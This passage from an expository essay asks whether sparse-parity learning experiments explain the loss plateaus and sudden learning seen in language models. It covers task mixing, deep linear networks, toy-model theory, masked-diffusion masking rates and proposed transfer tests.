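The conjecture also covers problems that a model does manage to learn. The model would learn them through easier intermediate skills and could end up with a general method that is less efficient than the best one. The parity results only partly support this. Networks benefit greatly from intermediate steps but can sometimes discard them afterwards. Weight decay removed most of the first solution in the grokking experiments, and a transformer can provably learn to answer without the written steps it trained on. For language models, the whole conjecture depends on how common such problems are,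 so it can't be used as evidence that they exist.

### Other architectures, optimisers and inputs

The limit on how much the gradient reveals applies to any network architecture, so no new architecture will make parities easy to learn in general. The results showing that networks can learn parities also cover a fair range of architectures, including a small transformer trained with Adam.

The main doubt about these experiments concerns their small size. The main grid stopped at 30 bits, while a language model may read 100,000 tokens at once. If tokens behaved like random bits, the $n^{k-1}$ rule would require about 10 billion examples to find a three-way dependence among 100,000 positions, and $10^{15}$ to find a four-way one. Either language models don't learn pure dependences of this kind, or something narrows the search. Distance is an obvious way to narrow it, since finding a three-way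 dependence among the nearest 100 tokens would take only about 10,000 examples.

Extrapolating from small cases is also risky because the power law got steeper for longer strings. Suppose training time grew as $n^2$ up to 30 bits and as $n^3$ beyond that. Training on 3,000 bits would then take a million times as long as training on 30, but extrapolating from the small cases would predict only 10,000 times as long.

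Because the inputs are uniformly random, the positive results are more impressive but also less typical. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* argues that hard targets are rare, because most functions of a few bits have a leap of 1 when each bit has a random bias. The paper proves a related result for Gaussian inputs and suggests that, since nature is noisy, these results may partly explain why gradient methods succeed in practice.

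The same thing happens with decision trees. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (2019) studies ID3, a standard method for building them. ID3 fails on parities when the bits are uniformly random, but it can learn parities of up to about $\log n$ bits on any distribution of independent bits that isn't too close to uniform. The paper describes the uniform distribution as in some sense unique.

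Bias doesn't make every parity easy to learn, though. If each bit is +1 in 75% of examples and 3 bits are relevant, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label is 0.19, which takes about 30 examples to detect. With 25 relevant bits, the covariance is about $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which takes about $5 \times 10^{14}$ examples to detect. In the theorem on random biases, the number of relevant bits stays fixed as the input gets longer, so this problem doesn't arise.

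Changing the inputs can therefore greatly shorten the plateau on a small parity, or remove it. In many settings, weights can improve while the loss is flat, but the measured training times do not carry over from one setting to another.

### Everything else a language model learns

A language model learns many other tasks during training, which could interfere with the search for a hidden feature or provide most of the solution. Even when all the tasks are parities, Amani and colleagues note that learning them together could be harder because of interference or easier because of shared information, depending on the architecture.

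In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found a very large benefit from mixing tasks. They trained transformers on in-context learning, where the model has to work out a rule from examples in its input. Each sequence contained 120 inputs, which for parity were 10-bit strings with their labels. The relevant bits changed from one sequence to the next, so the model couldn't store them in its weights and had to learn a method for finding them.

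The six tasks were two kinds of sparse parity and four kinds of regression, in which the labels are real numbers. The table shows the average number of training steps before the model left the plateau on three of them:

| Tasks trained together | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 3 bits | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000,000 | More than 1,000,000 | 35,600 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 |
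| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 |

Each training step used the same total number of sequences, so with six tasks only a sixth of them came from each task. The 2,300 steps therefore contained as much two-bit parity data as about 380 steps of training on that task alone.

During the plateau, accuracy on the two-bit task stayed at about 55% instead of 50% because the model had learned the best rule that ignores the earlier examples. For instance, if all 10 bits are equal, every pair of bits has parity +1, so it doesn't matter which pair is relevant. With all 45 pairs equally likely, a rule based only on how many bits are on can be right 55.5% of the time. The model still had to learn how to use the examples. Kim and colleagues argue that the tasks share some of this structure, so practising one helps with the others.

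They also found shorter plateaus in two other architectures and on natural-language tasks. One exception was Regbench, a task based on randomly generated automata (simple machines that produce strings of symbols). Adding other tasks did not shorten the plateau on Regbench, although adding Regbench shortened the plateaus on those tasks.

This is strong evidence against using the length of a plateau on one task to predict its length when that task is part of a varied mixture. The models still left the plateau abruptly, so it doesn't show that sudden learning disappears. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) speculates that the same is true of natural text, where models would plateau on a particular task whenever forming a new circuit is the main obstacle. In its experiments on an isolated task, the length of the transition depended more on the distribution of the data than on the size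 of the model, and an uneven distribution helped models leave the plateau sooner.

Pretraining also changes where later learning starts. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear in its weights. In that regime, training mostly reweights features the model already has. A parity network has to create its features, so it would be a poor model of fine-tuning even if it were a good model of pretraining.

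### Chosen because it shows the phenomenon

Researchers chose to study parity partly because its learning curves have plateaus and sudden jumps. The plateaus in parity training therefore can't be evidence that plateaus are common, just as a study of hospital patients can't show how common a disease is in the population.

Such a study can still show how the disease develops, and parity experiments can likewise show how a plateau can arise. They refute the general claim that a flat loss means no learning, since one counterexample is enough. The parity literature also includes exceptions, such as networks whose error fell steadily from the start and networks that generalised without a delay. These exceptions help to show what plateaus and delayed generalisation depend on.

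Researchers can reduce the selection problem by drawing tasks at random from a family, without looking at the learning curves first. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, did this with artificial grammars whose rules are random, with one setting that controls how sparse the rules are. With dense two-level grammars, transformers first learned to predict a symbol from its nearest relative in the grammar, and only later from the full context. The number of steps needed was proportional to $V$ for the first stage and $V^3$ for the second, where $V$ is the number of symbols. Doubling $V$ therefore doubles the steps needed for the first stage and multiplies those for the second by eight, which lengthens the plateau between them.

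With sparse grammars, the transformers showed no plateau and learned everything at once, in a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{V}$. Whether a model shows a plateau can therefore depend on a property of the data that varies continuously within one family of tasks. To apply this to real text, researchers would need to know where natural languages fall in that range.

### A plateau without a search

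Deep linear networks show that stepwise learning doesn't require a hard search. These networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them, so their output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Simon and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Saxe and coauthors, who solved the training equations for suitable starting weights. In their solution, the network learns the components of the relation between inputs and outputs one after another, starting with the strongest.

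A small example shows why. Let the target be $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where the inputs are independent and have variance 1, and let the network compute $a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, the product $r = ab$ for a component of strength $s$ follows the equation

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = 2r(s - r).$$

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $r$ itself. If both products start at one in a million, their growth is as follows:

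| Component | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, strength 1 | Time 5.8 | Time 6.9 | Time 8.0 |
| $0.5x_2$, strength 0.5 | Time 10.9 | Time 13.1 | Time 15.3 |

The loss stays flat until about time 5, falls steeply, levels off at 20% of its starting value and then falls again. Yet each input is strongly correlated with the target from the start, and linear regression would find both coefficients from a few examples. The plateaus come entirely from multiplying small weights together, as in the solvable model of Nam and colleagues.

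Loss plateaus have other causes too. In the shallow transformers studied in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, the main bottleneck was attention, which was slow to settle on the right parts of the input. Changing the attention directly made the plateau much longer or shorter. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the main bottleneck was learning to use the context at all.

A plateau followed by a sudden drop therefore doesn't show whether the cause is a search or slow multiplication, but varying the number of irrelevant inputs can. In the linear example, adding irrelevant inputs changes nothing if training follows the population gradient, while raising the starting weights from 0.001 to 0.1 brings the first drop forward from time 6.9 to 2.3. For a three-bit parity, doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

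### Toy models in general

Simon and colleagues give the broadest recent defence of toy models. The group of 14 includes Michaud, who proposed the quantization hypothesis, and Boix-Adserà, who worked on the staircase results. They argue that deep learning will have a theory resembling mechanics in physics, and that studying solvable cases is one way to reach it. Physicists learned a great deal about other systems from the hydrogen atom, and a solvable network can similarly reveal phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks.

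One reply to the complaint that such networks are too primitive to explain large language models is that a full explanation will take a long time, but partial theories are already useful. For example, engineers use the theory of very wide networks to scale a network's settings with its width, so that they can find a good learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a much wider one. This method has worked in practice, and anyone can check its prediction that the same learning rate will suit both models.

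The same paper predicts that its theory will break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. A parity network with 100 neurons is both small and handcrafted. If the right theory of large models fails there, we may learn little about large models from the parity network. A footnote adds the complementary view that any complete theory must also cover the simplified settings. The two views are compatible, but only a complete theory would connect parity to language models, and none exists yet.

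The paper's evidence for universal behaviour raises another difficulty for parity. Networks with different architectures often reach similar performance and form similar internal representations, although how similar the representations look depends on the measure. Simon and colleagues attribute part of this similarity to structure that natural datasets share, such as the power law in word frequencies and the way small parts combine into larger ones. Uniformly random bits have none of this structure, so parity may leave out what makes large networks behave alike.

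Solvable models can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Networks that are linear in their weights predict some behaviour of real networks well, but they often overestimate how much data real networks need because they can't learn new features. Theorists found this by comparing the models with real networks, and conclusions about language models drawn from parity need the same kind of check.

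### What a fair transfer test requires

A fair test of the parity account must be able to prove it wrong. Researchers should state what the account predicts before they run the experiment, and they need a rival explanation that predicts something different. They should also change the proposed cause to see whether the result changes.

Most of the existing evidence meets only part of this standard. The tests on tabular data changed the width and starting weights of real networks, but used data chosen for its resemblance to parity. The Llama experiments used fine-tuning data built to match the parity mixture. Most studies of language-model learning curves only observe training. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* intervened on attention in its small transformers, but for the large models Pythia and OLMo it reports similar symptoms early in pretraining, namely repetitive outputs and nearly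 identical internal states.

Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used an analysis of parity to change how a large model trains. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens. Training hides a random share $t$ of the tokens in each example, with $t$ usually drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

In their parity task, the sequence consists of the input bits and the label. The model can work out a hidden bit of the parity only if no other relevant bit is hidden, counting the label as one of them. The probability that exactly one of these $k+1$ bits is hidden is

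$$(k+1)\,t\,(1-t)^k,$$

which is highest at $t = 1/(k+1)$. For $k=6$ this is one seventh, and 40% of the examples are then informative, compared with 12.5% when $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The other examples still have a use, since they penalise confident guesses and so discourage memorisation.

The analysis predicts that, among ranges that start at 0, hiding between 0 and 24.6% of the tokens works best. Parity experiments with 6 relevant bits out of 20 supported this prediction. The ranges 0–20% and 0–30% did best, while 0–10% and 0–40% were slower and less stable. With the two best ranges, the model also generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training set, whereas a model trained only to predict the label showed grokking.

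For language, the authors predicted that very low and very high values of $t$ waste training. They trained ten models with 50 million weights, each on a different tenth of the range. Hiding around half of the tokens gave a loss of 3.62, compared with 3.88 for the full range. They then used the range 45–55% for models with 8 billion weights:

| Test | Hiding 0–100% | Hiding 45–55% |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, after short pretraining | 35.4% | 40.0% |
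| ARC-Easy, after short pretraining | 34.2% | 43.0% |
| GPQA, after fine-tuning | 34.4% | 40.2% |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| MATH, after fine-tuning | 34.1% | 34.2% |

The first three are multiple-choice tests, and the gains on them are substantial. On GSM8K and MATH, where the model has to write out an answer, a range of 50–100% did best, scoring 78.5% and 37.5%. Huang and Mirzasoleiman suggest that solving hard problems requires practice with few visible hints, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

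The study has a prediction and an intervention, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that hiding almost nothing or almost everything leaves a model little to learn on nearly any kind of data, with or without parities. The best range also came from the smaller language models, not from the parity analysis. Taken literally, the parity formula has its maximum at one half when $k=1$, where each hidden token depends on a single other token. That would suggest most of what the model learns from text involves no parity-like search. The study also derives the best range from statistics of the text, and predicting it in advance for a new dataset would be a stronger test.

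A different experimental design could test whether the parity mechanism still operates during language-model training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies a period in which models do worse than chance on a task, describes training models on ordinary text with artificial task sequences mixed in at a controlled rate. Testing the models on names that appeared in those sequences and on names that did not then distinguishes a failure to learn the task from a failure to generalise.

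In ten separate runs on a minimal version of the task, every model showed the dip. In nine, intervening on an internal state also switched from helpful to harmful or the reverse, by a fixed numerical criterion. So a common copying rule with a rarer exception is enough to produce the dip. The paper leaves open whether this is what happens in natural pretraining.

Researchers could mix three-bit parities into ordinary text in the same way and vary the number of irrelevant bits. If the model has to search, doubling that number should roughly quadruple the examples it needs. If the plateau comes from small weights multiplying, the number should make little difference. Researchers could also make each bit +1 in 75% of the examples, which should remove most of the plateau if the missing signal is the cause. These experiments would not show how common such problems are in natural text. To start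 on that question, researchers could track the model's loss on the check digit at the end of a book's ISBN. It should stay near 3.3 bits, the loss from guessing among ten digits, until the model has found the whole rule.
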